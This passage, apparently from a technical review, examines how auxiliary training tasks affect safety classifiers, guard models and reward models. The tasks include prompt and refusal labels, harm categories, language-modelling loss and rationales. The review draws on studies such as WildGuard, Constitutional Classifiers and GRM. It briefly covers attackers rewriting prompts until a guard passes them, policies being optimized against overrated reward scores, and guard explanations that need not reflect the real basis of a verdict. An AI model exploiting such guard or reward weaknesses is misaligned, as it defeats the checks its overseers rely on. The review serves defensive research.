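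The shared encoder also didn't stop the model from treating group names as signs of hate. Yuan and Rizoiu trained a version on all nine datasets and ran it on 305,235 tweets by 15 American public figures. Among the left-leaning figures, it flagged Ilhan Omar, a Democratic politician, most often. Her flagged tweets contained the words "muslim" and "muslims" 438 times, and they suspect that the model confused writing about Islam with attacks on Muslims. OpenAI's moderation classifier made a similar error with "all immigrants." If a group's name appears alongside hate in most of the training datasets, most of the heads train the encoder to make the same association.

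Training a classifier to predict the target of an attack might help more directly, because it would have to distinguish attacking a group from merely mentioning it. HatEval includes labels for the target and for aggressiveness, a rough measure of severity, but Yuan and Rizoiu did not use them.

### Prompt harm, response harm and refusal

Developers of guard models often train one model on several verdicts. *ExpGuard* (2026), a guard for financial, medical and legal text, judges the prompt when given only a prompt, and both the prompt and the response when given a pair. WildGuard, an open guard from the Allen Institute for AI, adds a third verdict on whether the response is a refusal. That verdict is useful in itself because a harmless response can be either a helpful answer or an unnecessary refusal.

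*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) compares a guard trained to give three verdicts with three guards that were each trained to give one. All four started from Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion weights. WildGuard has no separate heads and generates its three verdicts as text, one after another, so the tasks share every weight.

Learning all three tasks seemed to help greatly in detecting harmful responses and, as with emotion, the gain was much larger on outside data. Average F1 on four public benchmarks was 0.824 for WildGuard and 0.764 for the guard trained only on response harm. On the researchers' own test set, which they built the same way as most of their training data, the scores were 0.754 and 0.748.

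Another experiment in the same paper suggests that extra text caused this gain. The training data include 9,491 prompts from existing safety datasets, mostly written by crowd workers. These prompts have harm labels but no responses. When Rao and colleagues removed them and kept all three tasks, the gain disappeared.

| Response benchmark | Three tasks, all data | Response harm only | Three tasks, without worker-written prompts |
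|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.863 | 0.872 | 0.876 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.642 | 0.575 | 0.568 |
| BeaverTails | 0.844 | 0.785 | 0.796 |
| XSTest responses | 0.947 | 0.826 | 0.818 |
| Average | 0.824 | 0.764 | 0.764 |

The last two columns are close on every benchmark. The guard in the last column learned all three tasks and still had about 39,000 other prompts without responses, but it did no better than the response-only guard. The source of the removed prompts may also matter. Nearly all came from HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations published by Anthropic, and BeaverTails and SafeRLHF took many of their prompts from the same collection. This overlap does not explain the gain on XSTest, although that benchmark has only 446 responses.

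The auxiliary task of predicting prompt harm was still useful, because it let the developers train on prompts without responses, which can't teach a guard to predict response harm. A direct test of the tasks would train one guard on response harm alone and another on all three labels, using only the 37,976 prompt–response pairs for both.

The other two verdicts gained little or nothing. For refusals, the three-task guard was slightly better than the single-task guard on the researchers' own test set (0.886 against 0.873) and slightly worse on XSTest (0.928 against 0.933). For harmful prompts, the paper's summary table gives averages on public benchmarks of 0.861 for the three-task guard and 0.860 for the single-task guard. The detailed table, however, gives the single-task guard 0.870, which matches the mean of that guard's five scores. The paper's claim that multi-task training did better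 everywhere except on XSTest refusals is therefore doubtful.

### Harm categories

Category labels such as "fraud" or "self-harm" seem a natural auxiliary target because many safety datasets already include them. *GLiGuard* trains on the same texts as WildGuard and learns to predict 14 harm categories and 11 jailbreak strategies alongside its safety verdict. GPT-4.1 generated the category and strategy labels only for texts already marked unsafe, so errors in the safety labels carry over.

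The paper's experiments test whether using the extra outputs improves the final verdict, not whether learning to predict them improved the safety output. With the safety output alone, average F1 on five prompt benchmarks was 0.870. Flagging a prompt whenever either the safety output or the category output indicated harm raised it to 0.877. The largest gains were on SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, which contain only harmful prompts, so flagging more prompts can't lower their scores. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, which also contains harmless prompts, F1 fell from 0.730 to 0.690. Average F1 on responses was 0.827 with either method.

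In *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) came closer to isolating the effect of category labels. They trained guards based on Llama 3.1 8B to classify text as safe or unsafe and list the categories of harm involved. One version used 12 core categories plus "other", and a second added nine finer ones, such as malware and fraud. Both versions used the same texts and safe-or-unsafe labels.

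The finer list of categories raised average F1 on outside benchmarks from 0.787 to 0.803 over three seeds. Most of the gain came from XSTest, where F1 rose from 0.789 to 0.847, while the score on OpenAI's benchmark fell from 0.789 to 0.759. After the researchers added 5,200 synthetic refusals to the training data, the finer list no longer had an advantage, averaging 0.808 against 0.813 for the shorter one. The list was also part of the guard's instructions at test time, so the finer version had more information when classifying. Both versions predicted categories, so the experiment doesn't show how a guard that didn't predict them would have performed.

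Improving the main label had a far larger effect. The annotators had labelled whole conversations, so a refusal of a harmful request could count as unsafe. Ghosh and colleagues had three language models vote on whether the response in each unsafe conversation was itself unsafe. On WildGuard's test of harmful responses, this raised F1 from 0.51 to over 0.75.

### Other rules and policies

A guard often has to enforce rules that its training data did not cover. Ghosh and colleagues tried to prepare their guard for this with topic-following data, which consists of 1,080 dialogues in which a chatbot has instructions about what it may discuss. The guard must decide whether to engage with or deflect each user message. The rules are mostly about staying on topic, but the task resembles moderation because the guard must compare a message with written instructions.

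Adding this data raised average F1 on the outside benchmarks only from 0.808 to 0.816. The effect was larger on four categories missing from the safety training: financial, legal and medical advice, and requests for sexual or otherwise unsuitable images.

| New category | Safety data only | With topic-following data |
|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 0.722 | 0.748 |
| Legal advice | 0.875 | 0.890 |
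| Medical advice | 0.895 | 0.941 |
| Unsuitable images | 0.699 | 0.772 |

These gains are consistent with the guard learning to use the policy in its instructions rather than a fixed definition of harm, but they could also come from training on more dialogues. The researchers could have tested this by adding the same dialogues with shuffled decisions. The test prompts for the new categories were also synthetic, and real users may ask for such advice in less obvious ways.

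*Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (O'Neill, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gain from training on many policies. Its MultiTaskGuard takes a description of the policy as input along with the text, so one small model can enforce many policies. It averaged an F1 of 0.905 on seven public datasets, compared with 0.820 for guards trained on one policy each.

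Most of that gap could have other causes. MultiTaskGuard first trained on a million synthetic examples covering 251,000 policies, while each single-policy guard had at most 5,000 examples. Its loss also included terms for predicting hidden words and for giving stable answers when the input changed slightly. Its training inputs contained a generated explanation that could state outright whether the prompt was safe. On a separate hand-labelled benchmark of four policies, the gap shrank to 0.012, and MultiTaskGuard did slightly worse on attempts to hijack a model with hidden instructions.

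### Stance and the truth of rumours

For false content, the main label is often much harder to obtain than the auxiliary one. Deciding whether a rumour is true takes research, but anyone can tell from a reply whether its writer believes the rumour. *All-in-one* (Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga, 2018) used a dataset in which journalists had judged Twitter rumours as true, false or unverified. One of the researchers tried to label the rumours without professional training and matched the journalists only 60% to 65% of the time. Crowd workers, however, could label each tweet's stance as supporting, denying, questioning or merely commenting on the rumour.

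Stance is a promising auxiliary label because earlier studies found that rumours are more likely to be false when they attract many denials and questions. This relation might also hold for new events, even though the names and places differ. An earlier system used the proportions of supporting, denying and questioning replies as inputs, so it needed a stance classifier whenever it judged a rumour. Kochkina and colleagues instead trained their model to predict stance, much as Caruana did with the lab results of pneumonia patients.

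The network splits each conversation into branches, each running from the original tweet to a final reply. A shared layer processes the tweets of a branch in order. One head predicts the stance of every tweet, while two others use the state after the last tweet to predict whether the conversation concerns a rumour and whether the rumour is true. A vote across the branches then decides the verdict for the conversation. The total loss is the unweighted sum of the three losses, and a missing label adds nothing to it.

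The researchers left out one news event at a time for testing and trained on the others. This is a demanding test because the events differ not only in vocabulary but also in how many of their rumours were false or unverified. Of the 284 rumour conversations about the unrest in Ferguson, 266 were unverified, while 222 of the 229 about a rumoured Prince concert in Toronto were false. A classifier that had learned which answer was common in its training events could therefore fail badly on the event left out.

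A classifier trained on all three tasks judged whether rumours were true substantially better than one trained on that task alone, and better than one trained on that task plus either of the others. This is direct evidence that related labels can help on unfamiliar events. Stance labels covered only about 325 conversations, nearly all of which already had truth labels, so they added almost no text. Rumour detection added 4,023 non-rumour conversations, which a truth classifier could not otherwise have used. A gain from rumour detection could therefore come from the extra text, as in WildGuard, so a gain from stance is better evidence that the auxiliary task itself helps.

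Later work continued to predict stance and truth together. *Towards Explainable Fact Checking* (2021) reports that a 2019 research competition made this one of its official tasks. It also describes a 2020 system based on the transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that modelled the interaction between stance and truth more closely.

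## Keeping the language-modelling loss while training a classifier

Unlike predicting emotion, stance or harm category, language modelling needs no labels from annotators or other language models, because the text itself supplies the correct next token. Developers usually drop this task after pretraining, but some keep it as an auxiliary objective to protect features that the network learned from far more varied text than any safety dataset contains.

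### How fine-tuning distorts features

Developers typically turn a pretrained network into a classifier by adding a new head with random weights. Full fine-tuning then trains the head and the encoder together, while linear probing trains only the head. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared the two methods on image classifiers, using ten test sets that differed from the training data. It also tested a third method, which trains the head first and then fine-tunes the whole network.

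| Method | Average accuracy, familiar data | Average accuracy, OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

They explain the OOD losses with a two-layer linear network. In a small version of it, the input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and the correct output is x₁ + x₂. The encoder computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and the head multiplies it by v. Pretraining has already found the ideal feature, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the head only needs to learn v = 1. However, x₂ is zero in every training example.

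Training the head alone gives v = 1, and the network is then correct on all inputs. If both layers train and v starts at zero, gradient descent raises v and b₁ together until v·b₁ = 1, which fits the training data perfectly. With very small steps, v² − b₁² stays at its starting value of −1, so training ends at b₁ ≈ 1.27 and v ≈ 0.79. The weight b₂ never gets a gradient and stays at 1. For an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the network outputs 0.79 instead of 1, because the head has adjusted to a feature that changed only on familiar inputs.

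A lower learning rate would not help, since the calculation already assumes tiny steps. The distortion occurs because the encoder moves while the head is still far from its ideal value, and it doesn't require unusually large early gradients. Stopping early doesn't solve the problem either. Kumar and colleagues proved that, in their linear setting with near-ideal pretrained features, fine-tuning has substantial OOD error at every point in training. In the image experiments, even choosing the stopping point by OOD accuracy raised the fine-tuned average only to 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

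An auxiliary loss can limit the distortion. In the example, suppose the network's original head multiplies the same feature by u = 1 to predict a second quantity, also equal to x₁ + x₂. The developer keeps training on that task with the same inputs. If u stays fixed, both losses reach zero only when b₁ = 1 and v = 1, so the distortion disappears. If u can change too, training ends at b₁ ≈ 1.19 and v ≈ 0.84, which removes only about a quarter of the error. Both results hold for any auxiliary weight above zero, and neither requires examples in which x₂ varies.

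This account fits real networks less well. In one test on animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167, which is not much less. Full fine-tuning also beat linear probing on the two OOD sets that most closely resembled the training data, and it could do better when the pretrained features were poorer. The case for protecting features is therefore strongest when the pretrained network is good and the deployment data differ greatly from the training data.

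### The first GPT model

The remedy is older than this explanation. In 2018, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues at OpenAI described the first GPT model in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They pretrained a 12-layer transformer on more than 7,000 unpublished books and then fine-tuned it separately for each of a dozen language tasks. During fine-tuning they kept the language-modelling loss:

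L = L_main + λ·L_LM, with λ = 0.5

The main text credits the extra loss with better generalization and faster training. The paper's own comparison on eight tasks is less favourable.

| Task | With language-modelling loss | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 45.4 | 47.9 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 82.3 | 84.9 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 82.0 | 83.2 |
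| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 70.3 | 69.8 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 81.8 | 81.1 |
| Inference (QNLI) | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| Inference (RTE) | 56.0 | 54.4 |
| Average | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Radford and colleagues concluded that the auxiliary loss helps on larger datasets but not on smaller ones. RTE is an exception, since it has only 2,490 examples and showed the largest gain. Each task has only one score, so differences of about a point could also be noise. More importantly for safety classifiers, each task's test set came from the same benchmark as its training set, so the experiment could have missed a benefit that appears only on unfamiliar data.

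### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic later used the same idea in a type of safeguard that has been deployed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier reads the user's input and another reads the main model's output. The output classifier has to work while the response is still being generated, so it is a language model with an extra linear head that gives a harm score at every token.

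For a response of T tokens, t₁ to t_T, with a label y for whether the whole response is harmful, the loss is

L = λ·L_NTP(t₁…t_T) + Σ_T′ BCE(y, p(harmful | t₁…t_T′))

The first term is the next-token prediction loss. It doesn't contain the label y, so it trains the network to predict the text of harmful and harmless responses alike. The second term sums a cross-entropy loss over every prefix of the response, from the first token to the whole text. At each prefix, the classifier has to predict the label of the complete response, including the part it hasn't seen.

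The simplest choice for p is the head's score at the current token. This gives every position its own gradient and makes training stable, but it doesn't match how the classifier is used. Once a score crosses the threshold, the system stops the response, and a lower score later can't undo that. The alternative is the cumulative maximum, which is the highest score so far. Suppose the scores for a harmless three-token response are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. With the current-token score, the loss at the third token is −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22. With the cumulative maximum, p is still 0.7 at the third token and the loss is −ln 0.3 ≈ 1.20, so the classifier is penalized for the false alarm again at every later token.

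The cumulative maximum can make training unstable because only the highest-scoring position gets a gradient. Anthropic therefore blends the two:

p = (1 − ω)·(current score) + ω·(highest score so far)

The weight ω rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. This schedule changes the main loss and would work the same way without the next-token term. The probe loss in the later Constitutional Classifiers++ handles uncertain early tokens by reweighting positions and has no next-token term.

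A chatbot with both classifiers blocked over 95% of attacks that used techniques absent from the training data, compared with 14% without them. But none of the paper's experiments isolates the effect of the next-token term. They vary the classifier's size, the amount of training data, the number of text transformations, the categories of harmless content and the model from which training starts. A direct test would be to retrain the output classifier with λ = 0 and compare it with the original on the same attacks.

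In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues compare classifiers that give their verdict through a new head with classifiers that predict the next word after a prompt such as "The dialog was". The next-word version did better for both the input and output classifiers, especially the input classifier. They suggest that it stays closer to the pretraining task, adds no untrained weights and can use the description of the task in the prompt. They still chose a new head for the output classifier because it made streaming simpler. The comparison doesn't test the value of an auxiliary language-modelling loss, because next-word prediction is used here to express the main label.

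Classifiers also did better when they were built from a model that had only been pretrained than from versions of it trained as chat assistants. Anthropic's explanation is that assistant training gives the model its own idea of harm, which conflicts with the narrower definition the classifier has to learn. Preserving a network's features therefore helps only if they suit the new task.

### The Generalizable Reward Model

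The most direct evidence for keeping the language-modelling loss comes from reward models. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, set out to prevent the distortion that Kumar and colleagues had described. Their Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) keeps the original language-modelling head and adds a reward head, and both read the same features. The total loss is

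L = (1 − α)·L_reward + α·L_reg

The reward loss is −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)), where r is the score, x is the prompt, y₊ is the response that people preferred and y₋ is the one they rejected. The default α is 0.01, equivalent to an auxiliary weight λ of about 0.01. The researchers tried three versions of the second term, L_reg:

- The SFT regularizer, named after supervised fine-tuning, trains the language-modelling head to predict the preferred response.
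- The DPO regularizer uses the loss from direct preference optimization, a method of training language models on preferences. The loss falls when the head makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the original model.
- The third version is the DPO loss without the frozen copy, which saves memory.

The SFT regularizer is a variant of the usual next-token loss, −log σ(β·log π(y₊|x)), where π(y₊|x) is the probability of the whole response and β is 0.1. A response with a log-probability of −100 has an ordinary loss of 100 but a regularizer of about 10, so the effective weight on the ordinary loss is near 0.001. This estimate agrees with the paper's results, in which the ordinary loss worked about as well as the default method at α = 0.001 but did worse at α = 0.005.

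GRM's regularizers are derived from a game between the reward model and an adversary, a language model trained to get high rewards while staying close to a reference model. Substituting the known formula for the adversary's best strategy into the reward model's objective produces terms like the DPO and SFT losses. This derivation motivates the method but does not guarantee that it works, because it ties the adversary's probabilities exactly to the reward, whereas GRM uses a separate head that only shares features with the reward head.

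#### Results against the baselines

Most of the experiments used Gemma 2B, a small Google model, trained on either 400,000 or 40,000 preference pairs from the Unified-Feedback collection. The out-of-distribution tests were HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and human judgements from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model ranked correctly, where guessing would score 50%.

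| Method | Unified-Feedback, 400K | HHH, 400K | MT-Bench, 400K | Unified-Feedback, 40K | HHH, 40K | MT-Bench, 40K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| Reward loss only | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Margin | 72.0 | 75.0 | 72.6 | 69.6 | 69.8 | 71.0 |
| Label smoothing | 71.5 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 68.5 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
| Ensemble of three | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
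| GRM, DPO | 73.8 | 79.2 | 73.4 | 70.2 | 71.6 | 71.3 |
| GRM, DPO without copy | 73.9 | 79.7 | 73.0 | 71.4 | 76.6 | 72.1 |
| GRM, SFT | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

The margin baseline requires a larger score gap when one response is much better, label smoothing penalises overconfidence, and the ensemble averages three separately trained models. With 400,000 training pairs, the SFT regularizer raised accuracy by 6.4 points on HHH-Alignment but by only 1.1 points on familiar data. With 40,000 pairs, the gain on HHH-Alignment was 8.4 points. Accuracy on MT-Bench improved less, and with 400,000 pairs the ensemble did slightly better on that benchmark than any version of GRM.

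The choice of regularizer made little difference with 400,000 pairs. With 40,000, predicting the preferred response worked best and the full DPO loss worst. One possible reason is that the DPO loss repeats the main task through a second head, since it also trains the model to tell which response people preferred. If the labels are few or noisy, their gaps and errors affect both the DPO loss and the reward loss, whereas predicting the response gives the encoder a different task.

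The frozen encoder scored lowest in every column, so preserving its features was not enough, and it also had to learn about preferences. But this result depends on the amount of data. With only 8,000 pairs, the frozen encoder scored 68.8 on HHH-Alignment against 65.1 for the fine-tuned baseline, and the two were almost equal on MT-Bench. GRM scored higher than both on each test. An auxiliary language-modelling loss seems a useful compromise because it lets the encoder change while limiting damage to its existing features.

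#### What causes the gain

GRM's regularizer used the same preference data as the reward loss, so extra text cannot explain these results, though it might explain those of several multi-task experiments with safety labels. Yang and colleagues also tried regularizing on general pretraining text. This worked about as well with 400,000 preference pairs, but with 40,000 it raised HHH-Alignment only to 74.5, about half the gain from the preference data. Predicting relevant text may therefore help the encoder adapt to the new data as well as preserve its old features.

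The reward head is a possible confounder, because GRM's default head has two layers and the baseline's has one. The researchers also tested GRM with a one-layer head on RewardBench, a broader benchmark, and the gains remained. With 40,000 pairs, the SFT version raised the average score from 64.5 to 69.5 for Gemma 2B and from 68.2 to 78.3 for Mistral 7B. Setting α to zero in GRM removes the auxiliary loss without changing the architecture. This made OOD performance worse than with a small positive weight, though a weight of 0.1 was too large.

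Another control replaced the language-modelling loss with a term that directly rewarded high scores for preferred responses. With 40,000 pairs, it scored 70.0 on HHH-Alignment, about the same as the baseline, so the benefit did not come from adding just any regularizer. The experiments did not include Kumar and colleagues' method of training the head first and then fine-tuning the whole model, which targets the same distortion without an auxiliary loss.

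For safety classifiers, the most relevant part of RewardBench is its safety section.

| Model and training pairs | Reward loss only | GRM, SFT, one-layer head | GRM, SFT, default head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40K | 59.9 | 65.4 | 69.5 |
| Gemma 2B, 400K | 73.8 | 80.3 | 77.9 |
| Mistral 7B, 40K | 74.7 | 81.5 | 83.6 |
| Mistral 7B, 400K | 86.7 | 86.3 | 85.8 |

The gain was large in three of the four settings but disappeared when the bigger model was trained on the bigger dataset. An 8-billion-parameter GRM trained on another large dataset scored 89.4 on safety, compared with 87.8 for an existing reward model with the same base model and data. Most of its overall advantage came from reasoning questions. A company with a strong base model and hundreds of thousands of labels should therefore expect a much smaller safety benefit than the HHH-Alignment results suggest.

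These findings seem to contradict Radford and colleagues, who saw gains mainly on large datasets. The experiments differ in too many ways to identify the reason. Two notable differences are that Radford and colleagues tested on familiar data, where GRM's gains were also modest, and used a much larger auxiliary weight, which may interfere with the main task when there are few labelled examples.

#### Behaviour under optimization

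Using a reward model to choose responses or train a language model itself causes a distribution shift. The more strongly the language model optimizes for a high score, the more likely it is to produce responses that the reward model overrates. An attacker exploits the same weakness by rewriting a prompt until a guard model passes it.

Yang and colleagues measured this by using a second, stronger reward model to judge true quality. For each prompt, they generated up to 405 responses and used the reward model under test to select the best one. With Mistral 7B as the base, the responses GRM selected had an average quality score of about 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary reward model. GRM also did better when the researchers flipped 25% of the training labels. They then trained chatbots against each reward model and used GPT-4o to compare the answers on 100 prompts. The chatbot trained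 with GRM won 68% of comparisons and lost 27% when the reward model's base was Gemma 2B, and won 73% and lost 21% when it was Mistral 7B. The stronger reward model was trained on the full Unified-Feedback collection, so its quality scores may share some of the tested models' biases.

### A safety head on a frozen chatbot

Safety classifiers with frozen encoders can do better than GRM's frozen baseline suggests. *ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) puts a small safety head beside a chatbot's language-modelling head. The design looks like GRM's, but the safety head learns from the chatbot's existing features, and its loss has no next-token term. The λ in that loss weights an estimate of which individual tokens are harmful.

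With Gemma 2 9B as the chatbot and WildGuard's training data, ShieldHead had an average F1 of 79.3% on three prompt benchmarks and 84.3% on two response benchmarks. A WildGuard model built by fine-tuning Gemma 2 9B scored 77.1% and 82.9%, and did better than ShieldHead on only one of the five benchmarks, BeaverTails. ShieldHead differs from the fine-tuned guard in its token-level training as well as its frozen encoder, so the comparison doesn't prove that freezing helps, but it does show that a large chatbot's features can already contain most of what a safety classifier needs. Adding a next-token loss to ShieldHead would have no effect, because the encoder is frozen.

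### Scoring with the language-modelling head

A developer who keeps the language-modelling head could also use it to produce the score. An implicit reward model does this by measuring how much training has raised the probability of a response:

r(x, y) = β·ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

Here π is the trained language model and π_ref is the original. The DPO loss trains this score. An explicit reward model instead applies a separate head to the features. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin et al., 2025) investigates why implicit models often generalize worse than explicit ones, even with the same data, loss function and starting network.

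Their answer is that implicit models depend more on the exact words. Consider one training step on a preferred response y₊ and a rejected response y₋, with the features held fixed. The explicit model's score for a new response changes in proportion to

h · (h₊ − h₋)

where h, h₊ and h₋ are the features of the new, preferred and rejected responses. If the new response means the same as the preferred one and has similar features, its score rises, whatever words it uses. In an implicit model, the change also depends on which tokens the responses share. Next-token probabilities sum to one, so making "yes" more likely as an answer can make "sure" less likely. The score of a paraphrase can then fall when it should rise.

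Razin and colleagues proved that in an extreme case, where the features stay fixed and every response is one token long, an implicit model ranks pairs of tokens it never saw in training no better than chance, however long it trains. An explicit model can still rank them correctly if the tokens' features separate good responses from bad ones.

In a controlled experiment, they trained explicit and implicit models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement, using four ways to agree and four ways to disagree. Both were perfect on the original wordings. On paraphrases, explicit models remained perfect, but implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. This is far below chance, so training had taught them to prefer the wrong paraphrases.

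The researchers also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They trained both kinds of model to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit model identified valid routes with 99.3% accuracy, slightly above the explicit model's 98.0%, but could not generate any.

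On realistic data, the explicit model's advantage depended on the type of shift. The next table gives average accuracy for six language models with one to eight billion parameters, trained on a general chat dataset.

| Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| Paraphrased or translated responses | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |

Explicit models did better when the wording changed, but implicit models did better when the subject changed. The study does not establish why. For a safety classifier, a change in wording resembles an attacker rephrasing a harmful response, while a change in subject resembles applying a guard trained on chat to agent logs or code. A developer who expects both changes would need to test both kinds of score.

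A guard model that writes "safe" or "unsafe" uses its language-modelling head to estimate the probability of a verdict about the response. It is not an implicit reward model, which bases its score on the probability of the response itself. Razin and colleagues tested a design similar to the guard model, which asks a language model whether a response is good and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. Their main conclusions about explicit reward models also held for this design.

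## Explanations as additional training targets

A safe-or-unsafe label doesn't show which part of a message justifies it, but an explanation of the label, called a rationale, can. Developers can train a classifier to mark the words that justify the label, penalise it for relying on other words, or train it to explain the label in sentences.

### What each loss constrains

A developer can train a classifier to mark the words that justify its verdict by adding a head that classifies each token as part of the justification or not. The developer adds this head's average cross-entropy to the main loss. The verdict can depend on a shortcut even when the marked words are exactly right, because the main head can use other features.

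Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, constrained the main prediction itself. Annotators mark the irrelevant parts of each input, and the loss penalises the input gradient there, which measures how much the prediction changes when that part changes slightly:

L = L_main + λ · Σ_d (A_d · ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log p_k)²

Here A_d is 1 if part d of the input is irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and p_k is the probability of class k. The full loss also has a standard penalty on large weights.

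Summing log probabilities over the classes keeps the penalty strong for confident predictions. With two classes, let z be the raw score and p the probability of "harmful". The gradient of p with respect to the input x is p(1 − p)·∂z/∂x, and at p = 0.99 the factor p(1 − p) is only about 0.01. The gradient of the summed log probabilities is (1 − 2p)·∂z/∂x, and at p = 0.99 the factor 1 − 2p is −0.98. The penalty would therefore still be large for a confident false alarm that depends on a group's name.

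In the two-feature example, a similar penalty on the raw score would add λb² to the loss, where b is the weight on the shortcut s. If c is 90% reliable and s is 95% reliable, the decision follows c once λ exceeds about 0.22, and b approaches zero as λ grows.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez tested the penalty on small images that two different rules could classify perfectly. One rule compared the four corner pixels, and the other compared three pixels at the top. Without the penalty, networks learned the corner rule in every run, but penalising gradients at the corners made them learn the other rule. This required annotating about 5% of the training images, or only 50 images if every training batch included some of them. In another test, handwritten digits had a grey square in one corner, whose shade revealed the digit in training but was random at test time. An ordinary network scored 96% on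 plain digits and 55% on this test. Penalising the gradient at the squares overcame the problem.

Text is harder to annotate in this way. A group's name is relevant in an attack on that group but not in a harmless message, so annotators have to judge each message separately. The gradient also measures only the effect of small changes to an input. A classifier's output could stay the same after a slight change to a word's vector but still change when the word is replaced with another.

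A written explanation uses the ordinary next-token loss. If the label y comes before the explanation r, the loss for a message x is

−log p(y, r | x) = −log p(y | x) − log p(r | x, y)

The last term trains the model to justify a label it already has. It doesn't require the reasons in r to be the ones that produced y, so a model could pick the label from a group's name and then write a fluent account of a threat. If the explanation comes first, the label can depend on it, but the model can also ignore the explanation and predict the label directly from the message. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) notes that developers of reasoning guards generally don't test whether the explanations reflect the real basis of the decision.

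In *RealGuard*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) show that a plausible explanation can depend very little on the guard. They trained a small language model to explain the verdicts of an 8-billion-parameter guard. When the small model received both the text and the guard's internal states, an AI judge found 87.7% of its explanations acceptable. A version that never received the internal states still reached 83.8%.

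### Do written explanations reduce shortcuts?

Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) trained over 700 models to answer the question in their title, *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They used two sizes each of T5, BART and GPT-2, ranging from 140 million to 774 million parameters. The tasks were natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither) and multiple-choice questions about common sense. Training sets had 1,000 to 100,000 examples for inference and 1,000 to 7,598 for common sense. The training explanations were written by people. The models gave the answer before the explanation, so the explanations could help only through training.

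Both datasets contain shortcuts. In the inference data, for example, the word "sleeping" is a sign of contradiction. The researchers measured accuracy on test questions where such shortcuts give the wrong answer. For inference, they also used two outside datasets: CAD, in which people edited examples to change the correct answer, and HANS, which targets shortcuts based on sentence structure.

With little training data, training on explanations made BART and GPT-2 more robust on natural language inference. With more data, it reduced accuracy on the shortcut-defying questions for every model except the larger BART. It lowered T5's HANS scores at every data size. The common-sense results were more mixed, and most gains were no larger than the statistical error. Larger models generally benefited more than smaller ones from the same family. The experiments did not establish why extra data reversed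 the effect.

The researchers also ran Caruana's shuffle test, giving each training example another example's explanation. The table shows mean accuracy over five seeds for the larger BART model with 1,000 inference examples.

| Test | No explanations | Change with real explanations | Change with shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 84.62 | +1.05 | −0.59 |
| CAD | 71.20 | +1.75 | −2.11 |
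| HANS | 50.18 | +0.44 | +0.86 |
| Second sentence alone misleads | 73.68 | +1.56 | −1.81 |
| Known shortcuts fail | 73.82 | +2.04 | −2.51 |

Shuffled explanations made the model worse on every test except HANS, where all versions were near chance. The benefit therefore came from the content of the explanations rather than the extra writing task.

Some correct explanations also lowered accuracy. On the shortcut-defying common-sense questions, training on explanations of why the right answer was right raised accuracy by 2.2 points. Training on explanations of why the other answers were wrong lowered it by 3.7 points, and still lowered it by 1.7 after the researchers cut them to the same maximum length. This is a reason to train a guard model on explanations of what makes a message harmful before trying explanations that list all the rules it does not break.

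These results are hard to extrapolate to current guard models. Guard models are often trained on tens of thousands of labels, which made explanations less useful in this study. But they are also often ten times larger than the largest model tested, which might make explanations more useful.

### Marking words in the Lightweight Explainable Guardrail

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) applies word marking to a safety classifier. Its guard, LEG, has two heads that share an encoder with 22 million to 304 million parameters. One head classifies the whole prompt using a weighted average of the token features, and the other classifies each token as safe or unsafe.

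The word labels came from GPT-4o-mini. Language models tend to answer as if a question's premise is true, so asking why a prompt is unsafe can produce reasons even when it is harmless. Islam and Surdeanu therefore asked about every prompt twice, once why it was safe and once why it was unsafe. They kept the word labels only if both answers matched the true label, so one answer had to contradict its question's premise, and they used only the words that appeared in both answers. For a request to hack into an account and steal personal data, these were "hack" and "steal personal data". About two-thirds of the prompts in two datasets passed this check, as did 86% in a third. They used the remaining prompts to train only the prompt head.

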